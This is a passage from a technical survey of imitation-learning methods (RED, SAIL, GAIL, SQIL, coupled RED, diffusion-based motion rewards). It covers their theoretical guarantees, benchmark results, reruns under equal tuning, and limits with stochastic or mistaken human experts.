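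The 2020 follow-up by Wang and colleagues combines RED with GAIL by multiplying RED's reward by the discriminator's output D. If an overfitted discriminator gives 0.9 to a state-action pair far from the expert's data, where RED's reward is 0.05, the learner receives 0.045. Within the support, RED's reward is close to 1, so the discriminator can still steer the learner towards expert behaviour that the learner produces too rarely. The follow-up also reports that RED alone does poorly when demonstrations are sparse. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) builds an adversarial reward from the random-network idea itself.

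Wang and colleagues also concede in the original paper that the reward can become flat. If the expert sometimes takes every action in every state, its support contains every state-action pair, and with unlimited data the ideal reward would be 1 everywhere. They reply that with unlimited data, BC could learn the policy directly, without a reward. This is true, but it doesn't help someone with a moderate amount of data from an expert who occasionally takes almost any action.

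## Random experts and sparse demonstrations: the limits of a fixed support reward

Wang and colleagues introduced RED with experiments but no proof that a learner rewarded for staying in the expert's support would behave like the expert. Ciosek (2021) proved this in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* for deterministic experts, who always take the same action in the same state, but the proof doesn't extend to experts who vary their actions. Wang and colleagues found a second limit when they thinned out the demonstrations.

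### A guarantee for deterministic experts

Ciosek analysed the simplest support reward, which is 1 for every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for every other pair. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average reward per step. Ciosek's theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so the method doesn't need a trained network to estimate the support.

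Besides a deterministic expert, the theorem requires that the expert's policy can lead from any state to any other and doesn't visit states in a fixed cycle. The learner's final policy must have the same two properties. The first is a strong condition because the expert must keep returning to every state. The corridor expert violates it, since it never leaves the dock and never enters cell 1.

The bound also depends on the expert's mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps after which the expert's position says little about where it started. With |S| states, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recorded steps N satisfies

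N ≥ max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} · τ³/η²

Here η is the permitted error, measured in total variation. An error of 0.1 means that the shares of time the learner and the expert spend in any set of state-action pairs differ by at most 10 percentage points. For any true reward between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward per step is at most η below the expert's. A small error in total variation also implies a small Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the learner does well on GAIL's objective without a discriminator.

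The proof first calculates how much learned reward the expert itself would collect. With enough recordings, the expert rarely does anything the recordings lack. If it does so on a fraction κ of its steps, it would earn 1 − κ per step on average, so the best policy must earn at least as much.

The proof then uses the learned reward to bound how much true reward the learner loses relative to the expert. Because the expert is deterministic, a learned reward of 1 means that the learner did exactly what the expert would have done in that state. A learner that earns an average of 1 − κ per step therefore disagrees with the expert on only a fraction κ of its steps. A disagreement can take the learner to an unusual state, but if it then acts like the expert again, it soon returns to the states the expert usually visits. Each disagreement reduces true reward by at most 1 + 4τ, so the average loss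 per step is at most κ(1 + 4τ).

A clone has no such protection, because nothing in its training teaches it to return to the expert's routine after a mistake.

### A billion steps for a hundred states

Suppose there are 100 states, the mixing time is 5, and the researcher wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The first term in the maximum is 80,000 and the second is about 1,660, so

N ≥ 80,000 · 125 · 100 = 1,000,000,000

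A billion steps is far more than the learner needs. A deterministic expert with 100 states has 100 state-action pairs to record. Once the recordings include every pair, the reward is exactly right and more data doesn't change it. If the expert visited all states equally often and the recorded steps were independent, it would take about 520 steps on average to record every pair.

The gap arises because the proof requires enough recordings to reproduce how often the expert visits each state, although the reward depends only on which state-action pairs occur. The bound also contains three factors of the mixing time τ. One arises because consecutive steps resemble each other, and the other two because the loss from a disagreement grows with τ and is squared in the bound. The theorem therefore shows that the support reward can work, but it gives no practical estimate of how many demonstrations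 to collect, and no estimate at all for a robot with continuous states.

### An expert who chooses 70/30

Ciosek calls the assumption of a deterministic expert critical and explains why it cannot be dropped. In any environment with a fixed reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Reinforcement learning can therefore always maximize the reward with a deterministic policy, even if the expert acted randomly.

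Suppose an expert in a certain state chooses action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time, and the choice has no later consequences. No fixed reward makes this 70/30 split the only best policy. If the reward is higher for one action, the best policy always chooses that action. If the two rewards are equal, as they are under the ideal support reward, every mixture is equally good and the learner may settle on any of them.

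This argument applies only to learners that just maximise reward. A maximum entropy learner also gets a bonus for randomness, and with fixed rewards of log 0.7 for A and log 0.3 for B, it would choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. But those rewards encode how often the expert chooses each action, which the support leaves out. With the support reward and the same bonus, the learner would choose A and B equally often.

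GAIL can reach 70/30 without such a bonus because its reward changes with the learner's policy. If the learner currently chooses 80/20, the best discriminator gives A a reward of 0.63 and B a reward of 0.92, so the learner shifts towards B. Once it reaches 70/30, both actions have a reward of 0.69.

How much this matters depends on why the expert varies. An optimal expert mixes only equally good actions, so a learner that stays within the support also gets the best possible return, even if it chooses those actions in different proportions. If the expert varies because it makes mistakes, the learner can do much worse. Suppose the corridor expert presses left in cell 3 once in a thousand visits. The ideal support reward is then 1 for that action too, so a robot that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 collects as much reward as one that goes to the dock. The true return of the robot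 that moves back and forth is 0, compared with about 7.3 for the expert.

RED's networks would probably make this failure less severe, since their error tends to be larger for state-action pairs with few training examples. A rare mistake would then earn somewhat less reward than the usual action. But under RED's formulation, that difference is an error in estimating the support, and it shrinks with more recordings.

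### Ciosek's robots, and a method without a support estimate

For experiments with continuous actions, where exact matches almost never occur, Ciosek replaced the reward of 0 or 1 with 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair, a version the theorem doesn't cover. A pair 0.5 away from the data gets a reward of 0.75, and a pair 2 away gets −3.

Ciosek compared the distance reward with BC, GAIL, GMMIL (the kernel method from the RED experiments) and SQIL on the simulated robots Hopper, Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah in the PyBullet physics engine. All the methods except BC used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 500,000 steps of practice, with five runs each. With 16 expert episodes, every method except BC did well. With fewer, the ranking depended on the robot. The distance reward needed the least data to reach top performance on Ant, and GMMIL needed the most on Hopper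 and Walker.

In the first 50,000 steps of training on Hopper, the true return rose almost linearly with the learned return. This is encouraging because the theorem linking the two no longer applies when distance replaces exact matches.

The simpler reward also saved time. These are the run times for 500,000 steps on Hopper.

| Method | Run time |
|---|---|
| BC | 17 seconds |
| SQIL | 95 minutes |
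| Distance to the nearest recorded pair | 99 minutes |
| GAIL | 214 minutes |
| GMMIL | 449 minutes |

GAIL's extra time went into its discriminator, which Ciosek trained on 500 batches of data after every 32 steps of practice. Training it less often would have narrowed the gap. GMMIL was slowest even though Ciosek had simplified it to compare each pair with only its eight nearest neighbours in each dataset.

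*SQIL* (2019) introduced the fastest of the methods that practise. It needs neither a discriminator nor an estimate of the support. The learner stores the expert's pairs with a reward of 1 and its own pairs with a reward of 0, then trains on equal numbers of both. If the learner starts to produce a pair that the expert also produces, that pair appears in training with both rewards. As Ciosek points out, its average reward is

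ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

This is the output of GAIL's best possible discriminator. The label on each stored pair is constant, but the average reward changes with the learner. For the 70/30 expert and an 80/20 learner, A averages 0.47 and B averages 0.60, so SQIL pushes the learner toward the expert's 70/30 split, as GAIL does. In the original tests, which included Atari games and MuJoCo robots, SQIL did better than BC and about as well as GAIL, but it has no performance guarantee like Ciosek's.

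### One pair in twenty

RED's good results in 2019 came from complete trajectories. In their 2020 follow-up, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (SAIL), Wang and colleagues kept only every 20th state-action pair, as Ho and Ermon had done. This left 200 pairs instead of 4,000 for most robots, and 4,000 pairs for Humanoid, which had 80 trajectories.

The table shows each method's best policy from five random starts, with its score averaged over 50 test runs. "GAIL" uses the usual reward −log(1 − D), while "GAIL-b" uses D itself, which can't exceed 1. SAIL multiplies D by RED's reward.

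| Robot | BC | RED | GAIL | GAIL-b | SAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 312 | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
| Reacher | −8.8 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,892 | −0.2 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 248 | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
| Ant | 1,752 | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 539 | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 | 10,413 |

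Some of RED's scores suggest that the robots learned little more than to stay upright. The benchmark gives Hopper and Ant one point for every step they remain healthy, so standing still for a full run of 1,000 steps scores about 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues had reached a similar score on Hopper with a constant reward and no demonstrations. HalfCheetah gets no points for staying healthy, so standing still scores about 0.

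Sparse data may have left RED with a support reward that is positive and nearly the same everywhere. This would produce the pattern, because the robot would then gain most by not falling. SAIL's success fits this explanation, since multiplying D by a nearly constant number changes little. If RED had given almost no reward between the recorded pairs, SAIL would probably have failed too.

But sparse data may not fully explain the drop in RED's performance. In 2019, RED did well on HalfCheetah and Ant only when the policy started as a clone of the expert, and the 2020 paper does not mention starting this way. Sparse data is a more plausible explanation for the drop on Hopper and Walker2d. RED did best relative to BC on Humanoid, where it had 20 times as many pairs as on the other robots.

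Picking the best of five policies makes RED's failure more convincing, because one unlucky run can't explain it. It also makes the scores of the successful methods look more dependable than they are. On Humanoid, two of GAIL's five runs settled on poor policies, but the table omits them.

### What multiplication adds

SAIL multiplies RED's reward by D. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the product can't exceed the smaller of the two, and a pair outside the expert's support earns little if either is low. Adding the rewards would lose this property. For example, such a pair with 0.05 from RED and 0.9 from an overfitted discriminator would get 0.95. Wang and colleagues tried the sum in preliminary experiments, and it did noticeably worse.

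"Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning" proves that, as data accumulate, SAIL rules out state-action pairs foreign to the expert at least as fast as the faster of RED and GAIL. The proof assumes that the errors of both RED and GAIL shrink at certain rates, but nobody had established such a rate for GAIL or for RED's neural networks.

Much of SAIL's advantage over ordinary GAIL comes from using D instead of −log(1 − D) as the reward. On Ant, this change alone raised GAIL's score from 1,013 to 3,413, and multiplying by RED's reward raised it further to 4,176. Multiplying the rewards made the clearest difference on Humanoid. RED's policy walked poorly there but never fell. GAIL-b's policy occasionally fell, so its score had a standard deviation of 1,859. SAIL's policy copied the expert in all 50 test runs, and its score had a standard deviation of 52.

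Because D still responds to the learner, SAIL would also push an 80/20 learner towards B if the expert chose 70/30.

### Lunar Lander without early endings

The experts in the robot experiments were other programs. Wang and colleagues also used a human expert, who supplied 10 demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. A run normally ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands, so the environment itself discourages crashes by cutting off further reward.

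The researchers then removed this help. In one version, only a successful landing ended the run. In another, every run continued until the time limit, so the learner had to work out from the demonstrations that it should land and then do nothing. The table shows average scores, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Method | Normal rules | Only landing ends a run | Only the time limit ends a run |
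|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 100 | – | 100 |
| RED | 14 | – | −39 |
| GAIL | 258 | −7 | 170 or −69 |
| GAIL-b | 251 | 4 | −69 or 170 |
| SAIL | 263 | 252 | 257 |
| Human expert | 254 | 254 | 254 |

The two entries are uncertain because the paper's main text lists 170 for GAIL and −69 for GAIL-b, while its appendix swaps the two scores. SAIL beat both in either case.

GAIL agents often hovered near the goal and kept collecting reward instead of landing. In the version of the task where only landing ended the run, survival bias further discouraged landing. Adding a learned reward for the absorbing state, as Kostrikov and colleagues proposed, raised GAIL's score in this version from −7 to 110 and GAIL-b's from 4 to 186, while SAIL scored 252 without it.

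SAIL did better because it gave a much higher reward for doing nothing after touchdown than for firing an engine. RED and GAIL also gave doing nothing the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. RED on its own scored badly even under the normal rules, so its reward was useful here mainly as a correction to GAIL's. Even with this correction, SAIL switched back and forth during training between landing and partly hovering, as did the other adversarial methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is never negative.

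### Measuring the learner as well as the expert

SAIL combines RED's fixed networks with a discriminator that is updated during training. In *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation*, Li and colleagues dropped the discriminator and used random networks to estimate the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's. They built the reward into a world model, a set of networks that compresses each observation into a list of numbers z and predicts how actions will change z. The agent plans by trying out action sequences inside this model.

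One predictor is trained on the expert's data and a second on the learner's. Both are trained to match the same five random networks, with one of the five picked at random for each update. If a state-action pair appears n times in a predictor's training data, the predictor's best output for that pair is the average output of the n networks picked for it. This average tends to get closer to the mean of all five networks as n grows, so the predictor's distance from that mean gives an estimate of how often the pair occurred, not just whether it did.

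For each predictor, Li and colleagues compute an unfamiliarity score b, which is 0.9 times the squared error plus 0.1 times an estimate of 1/√n. In all their main experiments, the reward was

R(z, a) = −0.8 σ b_expert(z, a) + 0.2 σ b_learner(z, a)

The first term penalises behaviour that is unusual for the expert. The second pays a bonus for behaviour that is new to the learner. With σ = 1 and made-up scores, it works like this:

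| Pair | b_expert | b_learner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the expert, new to the learner | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Typical of the expert, familiar to the learner | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Unusual for the expert, new to the learner | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Unusual for the expert, familiar to the learner | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.39 |

The learner gets the highest reward for expert behaviour that it hasn't tried yet. But the reward is no longer fixed, because it falls as the learner repeats a state-action pair. It also shifts as the world model changes how it represents states, so even the expert's predictor has to keep training. Unlike GAIL, the method never trains a network to distinguish the expert from the learner.

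Li and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. They trained each method three times on 100 expert trajectories. The comparison included IQ-MPC, an adversarial world model from the same researchers, and IQ-Learn, which learns long-term values directly and was run without a world model. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Task | BC | IQ-Learn | IQ-MPC | Coupled RED |
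|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Bin Picking | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Reach Wall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Stick Pull | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Stick Push | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Soccer | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The gap on Stick Pull is far too large to be luck, even with three runs. The gap on Soccer between coupled RED and IQ-Learn is less certain. IQ-MPC did worse than IQ-Learn on five of the six tasks despite its world model, so a world model alone doesn't explain coupled RED's success. Li and colleagues blame IQ-MPC's results on a critic that distinguishes expert from learner too easily, the same problem that a strong discriminator causes in GAIL.

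One hundred complete trajectories contain far more data than the 200 pairs in the SAIL experiments. In a smaller test on Bin Picking and a running task, the method also reached the expert's level with five trajectories. This suggests it can work with fewer demonstrations, but the researchers did not thin out the trajectories as Wang and colleagues had.

They also compared coupled RED with SAIL on three movement tasks. SAIL failed to learn on Humanoid Walk, whereas coupled RED came close to the expert's performance. Coupled RED had a world model and SAIL did not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards themselves. The world model clearly matters, because computing the coupled reward from raw observations made results slightly worse on a simple task and failed completely on a complex one.

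### Freezing a model of how people move

SMP, the reward that Mu and colleagues take from a frozen diffusion model, stays closer to RED's original idea. For each short clip of the learner's motion, the program adds random noise ε at three different strengths, and the model predicts each noise as ε̂. Mu and colleagues then set

r = exp(−w · average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

where w controls how quickly the reward falls. This has the same form as RED's reward.

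Diffusion models probably cope better with sparse data because of how they are trained. RED's predictor is trained only on the recorded pairs, so its output elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalise. A diffusion model is trained on recordings with varying amounts of noise, so it also learns about the space around them. Heavy noise gives useful guidance to a clumsy learner but hides fine detail such as jitter. Light noise reveals that detail but is less reliable far from the data. Averaging over three noise strengths also made the reward much steadier. When Mu and colleagues used a single random strength, the character often stood still or fell backwards instead of doing a backflip.

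The SMP experiments also included imitation with no task reward, using one recorded clip for each of six motions, from walking to a cartwheel. The average position error was 4.6 cm for both SMP and AMP, the adversarial method for character motion, but 24.6 cm with a frozen AMP discriminator. So a fixed reward like SMP's can match an adversarial one even with a single recording of a motion.

Other fixed models have done less well. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* also trains on noisy recordings, but learns a single number for how closely a motion resembles the expert's. With 74 walking clips, NEAR and AMP had the same average pose error, 0.51. With a single clip, NEAR's error was 0.66 on a mummy-style walk and 0.78 on a spin-kick, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for AMP. The paper's explanation is that AMP's classifier only has to separate two sets of motions, while NEAR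 has to model the expert's whole distribution, which is harder with little data. NEAR's reward isn't entirely fixed, because the algorithm switches between noise levels as the learner improves. These switches sometimes made the reward drop suddenly.

A frozen reward has practical advantages over one that changes during training. Once researchers have trained SMP's model, they can discard the recordings and use the same model for many tasks. They can also combine styles. Mu and colleagues trained a character to move with outstretched arms and high knees at once, although no recording showed the combination. They used the model's predictions for the upper body from the first style and for the legs from the second. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes the same kind of reward for robots, in which a frozen diffusion policy scores short sequences of actions.

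But the problem of the 70/30 expert remains. Mu and colleagues report that their policies can end up using only a few of the recorded skills, especially when the dataset is large. They suggest specifying which skill the diffusion model should use in each situation. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* describes a similar method. It keeps SMP's model frozen and trains an additional network on the recorded motions, weighted by relevance, so that the reward depends on the situation.

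## The methods rerun under equal conditions

Most of the scores so far come from papers in which researchers tested their own method, using their own data and tuning. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank implemented the methods in one codebase and tuned each with the same number of trials. In the paper's 2021 version, they advised readers to try non-adversarial methods first. They reversed this advice after rerunning the comparison for the 2023 version, in which GAIL did best overall.

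### The first comparison

In a 2021 comparison, each method got 20 tries at finding good settings and then five final runs on each of four simulated robots. The comparison included DRIL (disagreement-regularised imitation learning), which trains several clones on the expert's data and rewards the learner for staying where the clones agree. These are the other methods' scores on two of the robots.

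| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 509 | 1,006 |
| GMMIL | 226 | 1,193 |
| AIRL | 24 | 445 |
| GAIL | −863 | 13 |
| RED | −1,374 | 641 |

The advice is based on the results for BC and GMMIL, which did best. But the results don't show that non-adversarial methods are better as a group, because RED also has no discriminator and came last on HalfCheetah.

The experiment had other limits. The "expert" recordings came from a program of middling skill, so even a perfect copy would have earned a middling score. All the methods that involve practice used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, which itself did poorly on Walker2D, so a low score there may reflect the algorithm and not the learned reward. Scores also varied widely between the five runs, so the small gaps in the table probably mean little.

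### The rerun two years later

For the 2023 version, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used recordings of real experts in the MuJoCo simulator. They allowed 30 tries per method and ten final runs, and trained every method except BC with the off-policy algorithm SAC. All of these methods also got the marker for absorbing states that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed. Some needed further changes:

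- GMMIL compares the learner with a random batch of the expert's pairs at each update, because comparing it with all of them would take too long.
- RED's predictor gives adjusted weights to its training examples to account for the added absorbing states.
- DRIL uses one network with parts randomly switched off in place of several separate clones. It also keeps training the policy to copy the expert's actions.
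- GAIL became a family of methods. The search could choose AIRL's reward formula, add its shaping term, or pick from several ways to keep the discriminator from overfitting. AIRL therefore has no row of its own.

Two methods, AdRIL and PWIL, were new to the comparison. AdRIL extends SQIL's constant rewards by giving a negative reward to pairs from the learner's older policies. PWIL matches each of the learner's steps to nearby expert pairs that it has not yet used up in that run, and gives a higher reward for a closer match.

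The first number in each table cell is the score from 5 expert trajectories, and the second is the score from 25. Each score is an average of the middle half of the results.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 588 / 4,698 | 52 / 5,551 | 701 / 3,272 | 909 / 4,956 |
| GAIL | 5,439 / 5,558 | 11,239 / 11,392 | 3,518 / 3,468 | 5,110 / 5,056 |
| AdRIL | 1,192 / 5,246 | 37 / 11,244 | 3,584 / 3,580 | 169 / 4,963 |
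| PWIL | 3,168 / 5,040 | 10,776 / 10,786 | 3,530 / 3,418 | 3,679 / 3,855 |
| GMMIL | 575 / −8 | 300 / 620 | 820 / 855 | 60 / 13 |
| RED | −91 / 284 | −112 / −63 | 2,501 / 324 | 1,052 / 246 |
| DRIL | −89 / 1,078 | −63 / −60 | 367 / 9 | −21 / −30 |

GAIL did almost as well with 5 trajectories as with 25. BC needed the larger dataset, and even then reached only about half of GAIL's score on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, GAIL also beat SAC trained on the true reward, which scored 2,087 after three times as much training, so a learned reward can be easier to train on than the true one.

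GAIL still had an advantage, because its search ranges drew on the study by Orsini and colleagues, who had already trained hundreds of thousands of adversarial imitators. No similar study existed for RED or GMMIL. The results also don't show which change reversed the ranking, because so much changed between the two versions, including the data, the simulator and the learning algorithm.

GMMIL, RED and DRIL failed in almost every case, despite considerable extra tuning. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had got the original on-policy versions to work in an early version of their code, and they suspect a fundamental problem in the move to off-policy learning. That problem can't affect every implementation, because Ciosek's GMMIL did well with 16 expert episodes and used the same learning algorithm as SQIL, which depends on stored experience.

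RED's score on Hopper fell from 2,501 to 324 as the data grew, which is odd and may come from the tuning. The search ranked settings by a method's score on its worst robot. If RED failed on Ant whatever the settings, doing well on Hopper would not have raised a setting's rank.

The failures might also have been hard to notice without access to the true reward. The learner collected more and more learned reward during training, just as it would in a successful run.

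### Details that change the ranking

Orsini and colleagues tested which choices in an adversarial method matter. They built one configurable program with more than 50 options and trained over 120,000 agents with settings drawn at random, then removed the clearly bad options and trained over 250,000 more, again at random. The ten tasks involved five MuJoCo robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice because they had two sets of demonstrations. The researchers judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, roughly what someone would get from the best of 13 random tries.

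The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered because off-policy algorithms needed much less practice. Rescaling each number in the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often had a larger effect than either the algorithm or the reward formula. It helped a lot on some tasks and hurt on others, so two papers that differ in whether they rescale could easily rank the same methods differently.

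A discriminator with a single hidden layer worked best. Without strong protection against overfitting, it also had to learn 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard remedies for overfitting, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because the untrained discriminator and value estimates soon degraded it.

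AIRL's additions to the discriminator did not speed up imitation. The shaping term made little difference, and including the policy's action probabilities made results significantly worse, mainly because this works badly with SAC. Fu and colleagues had added both to get a reward that transfers, but the study did not test transfer.

Human demonstrations changed some of these conclusions. People sometimes pause before acting, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. In the door and hammer tasks, people also decided when they were finished, while the learner always had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it probably could not match the demonstrations exactly. With human data, the discriminator did better when it ignored actions, perhaps because the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed.

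The best reward formula also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) did best with demonstrations from programs, and GAIL's −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's formula infinitely penalizes visiting a state the expert never visits, whereas GAIL's penalty is limited. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a limited penalty helps when the learner can't avoid such states. They had human data for only two tasks, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

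### Choosing settings without a reward

Both comparisons chose settings by the hidden true reward. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained BC, an adversarial method and PWIL with 100 different settings each, five times over, on nine tasks. Then they simulated a user who tries 25 settings and picks one without seeing the true reward, using one of four substitutes:

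- how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the recorded states
- how far the states the policy visits are from those the expert visits, measured as the distance one set would have to move to match the other
- the prediction error on which RED bases its reward
- the total learned reward

Comparing visited states worked best for all three algorithms. Choosing both the algorithm and its settings this way gave scores close to the expert's. RED's measure did well on the MuJoCo robots but worse on the hand tasks. Hussenot and colleagues think the measure may need adapting when starting positions vary more.

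The learned reward was usually a worse measure of imitation than a simple comparison of the agent's actions with the expert's. An adversarial reward changes during training, so a total of 500 in one run can't be compared with 600 in another. RED avoids this problem because its reward is fixed, but the failed runs of 2023 suggest that a rising total is still poor evidence of good imitation.

Another option is to tune the settings on a task whose reward is known and reuse them. The next table shows the results for Ant, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

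| Settings tuned on | BC | Adversarial | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant itself | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Walker2d | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

On Ant, the adversarial method beat BC with settings tuned on Ant but lost badly with settings tuned on any other robot. On HalfCheetah, however, it scored at least 0.83 with settings tuned on any of the other four robots, compared with at most 0.42 for BC. In 2023, GAIL did well with the same settings on all four robots at each dataset size, but the search had tested those settings on all four. Copying settings from a task outside the search is riskier, and Hussenot and colleagues got better results when they chose settings by comparing visited states on the task itself.

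Tuning on the true reward remains common. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) searched for the settings with the highest average reward. *SynIL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, tuned one setting by hand to get the best correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

### When cloning is enough

BC's improvement with more data raises the question of when practice is needed at all. The classic bound on BC's extra cost grows with the square of the task's length T. Foster and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't contain T. It covers BC trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each recorded action. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the bound is

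J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is a policy's average total reward, R is the largest total reward possible in a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of expert trajectories. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

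The classic bound is looser because it starts from the error rate per step. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one run in ten contains a single mistake, or that one run in a thousand consists entirely of mistakes. The classic proof must cover the worse case, in which a tenth of all runs go wrong. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. This share is the same whether the expert acts and the clone is checked against it or the reverse, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. What the clone does after a mistake no longer affects the proof, since a run with a mistake can lose at most R.

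If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T, so the possible loss grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in general, even one that can query the expert during training. In their experiments on Walker2d and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the clone's loss as a share of the possible reward.

Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. With such experts, the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, so halving it takes four times as many. If every step earns reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with T², where T is the episode length.

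The theorem also assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses BC without this assumption. The error bound then includes the gap between the expert and the best candidate, multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner could observe only part of the state. BC's errors grew strongly with length, and DAgger's grew less. Together with the results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that errors grow with length mainly because the policy can't represent the expert, rather than because data is scarce. Human demonstrators who rely on memory create the same problem.

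Continuous actions are another difficulty. In the control problems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, errors grow exponentially even when the expert's actions are easy to learn. Almost any ordinary prediction problem can be built into such a task, so a clone may predict the expert's actions as well as the data allow and still fail when it acts. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends committing to several actions at a time and collecting data away from the expert's usual path. It explains that ordinary recordings can only be used to confirm that the clone matches the expert near that path.

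*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a reply to Foster and colleagues, considers noisy feedback from the expert and argues for querying the expert during training, as DAgger does. Foster and colleagues mention earlier results in which practice without an expert also reduces the effect of the task's length, so the theory allows for IRL and GAIL to outperform BC.

### Recognising goals with learned policies

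*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) compared BC, GAIL and AIRL for a different purpose: to try to recognise where someone is heading from the first part of their path. The researchers trained one policy per possible goal, on demonstrations of people or programs pursuing it, and chose the goal whose policy best predicted the observed actions. GAIL and AIRL needed demonstrations of equal length, so the researchers let every run continue for a fixed time instead of stopping at the goal.

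In one set of grid-world tests with two possible goals, BC's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.80 after a tenth of the path, compared with 0.57 for GAIL and 0.53 for AIRL. With six goals and a fifth of the path, GAIL scored 0.71, AIRL 0.68 and BC 0.63. BC's scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.31 in these two tests, so its disadvantage with six goals is uncertain.

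This use suits BC because the policies never have to act, so mistakes can't compound. Elhadad and colleagues score each policy by the squared difference between its actions and the observed ones, which is close to what BC minimises in training. Hussenot and colleagues used the same kind of measure to choose between algorithms and got about the same performance as BC, even on tasks where another algorithm was better.

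## Human experts who err: inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour

A cloned policy can predict a person's next move without representing what the person wants. Inferring a reward requires working out which of the person's actions were mistakes. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that mistakes are random and that those that lose a lot of reward are rare. But people also make systematic mistakes, which they repeat whenever the same situation comes up.

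Suppose a driver speeds on every trip. On each trip, speeding saves time worth 1 unit of reward but adds a 1 in 500 chance of a crash, which would take away 1,000 units. The average loss is 2 units, so the driver would do better to keep to the limit. The driver speeds because they mistakenly believe the added chance is only 1 in 2,000, which would make the average loss 0.5 units.

If an IRL algorithm is given the true risk of a crash and models the driver as knowing it too, it infers that the crash penalty is less than 500 units. An agent trained on that reward also speeds. If the algorithm instead accounts for the driver's false belief, it can infer only that the penalty is less than 2,000 units, which doesn't determine whether speeding is worthwhile. Correcting for the mistake prevents the wrong conclusion but leaves the ambiguity that exists even with a perfectly rational expert.

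Neither GAIL nor RED infers what the driver wants. GAIL's policy learns to speed because the discriminator could otherwise distinguish it from the driver. RED rewards speeding and gives a low reward for driving at the limit because the recordings contain no examples of it. The methods differ more if the driver keeps to the limit on one trip in ten.

| Method | Driver always speeds | Driver speeds on 90% of trips |
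|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Always speeds | Speeds on 90% of trips |
| RED with the ideal support reward | Always speeds | Any mixture, since both choices earn 1 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, then training for the highest reward | Always speeds | Always speeds |

For the second driver, maximum entropy IRL gives speeding a reward that is log 9, or about 2.20, higher than that for keeping to the limit. It treats the safe trips as mistakes, so an agent that maximises this reward does worse than the driver. Correcting for mistakes in this way helps when the right action is also the usual one.

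### One behaviour, many explanations

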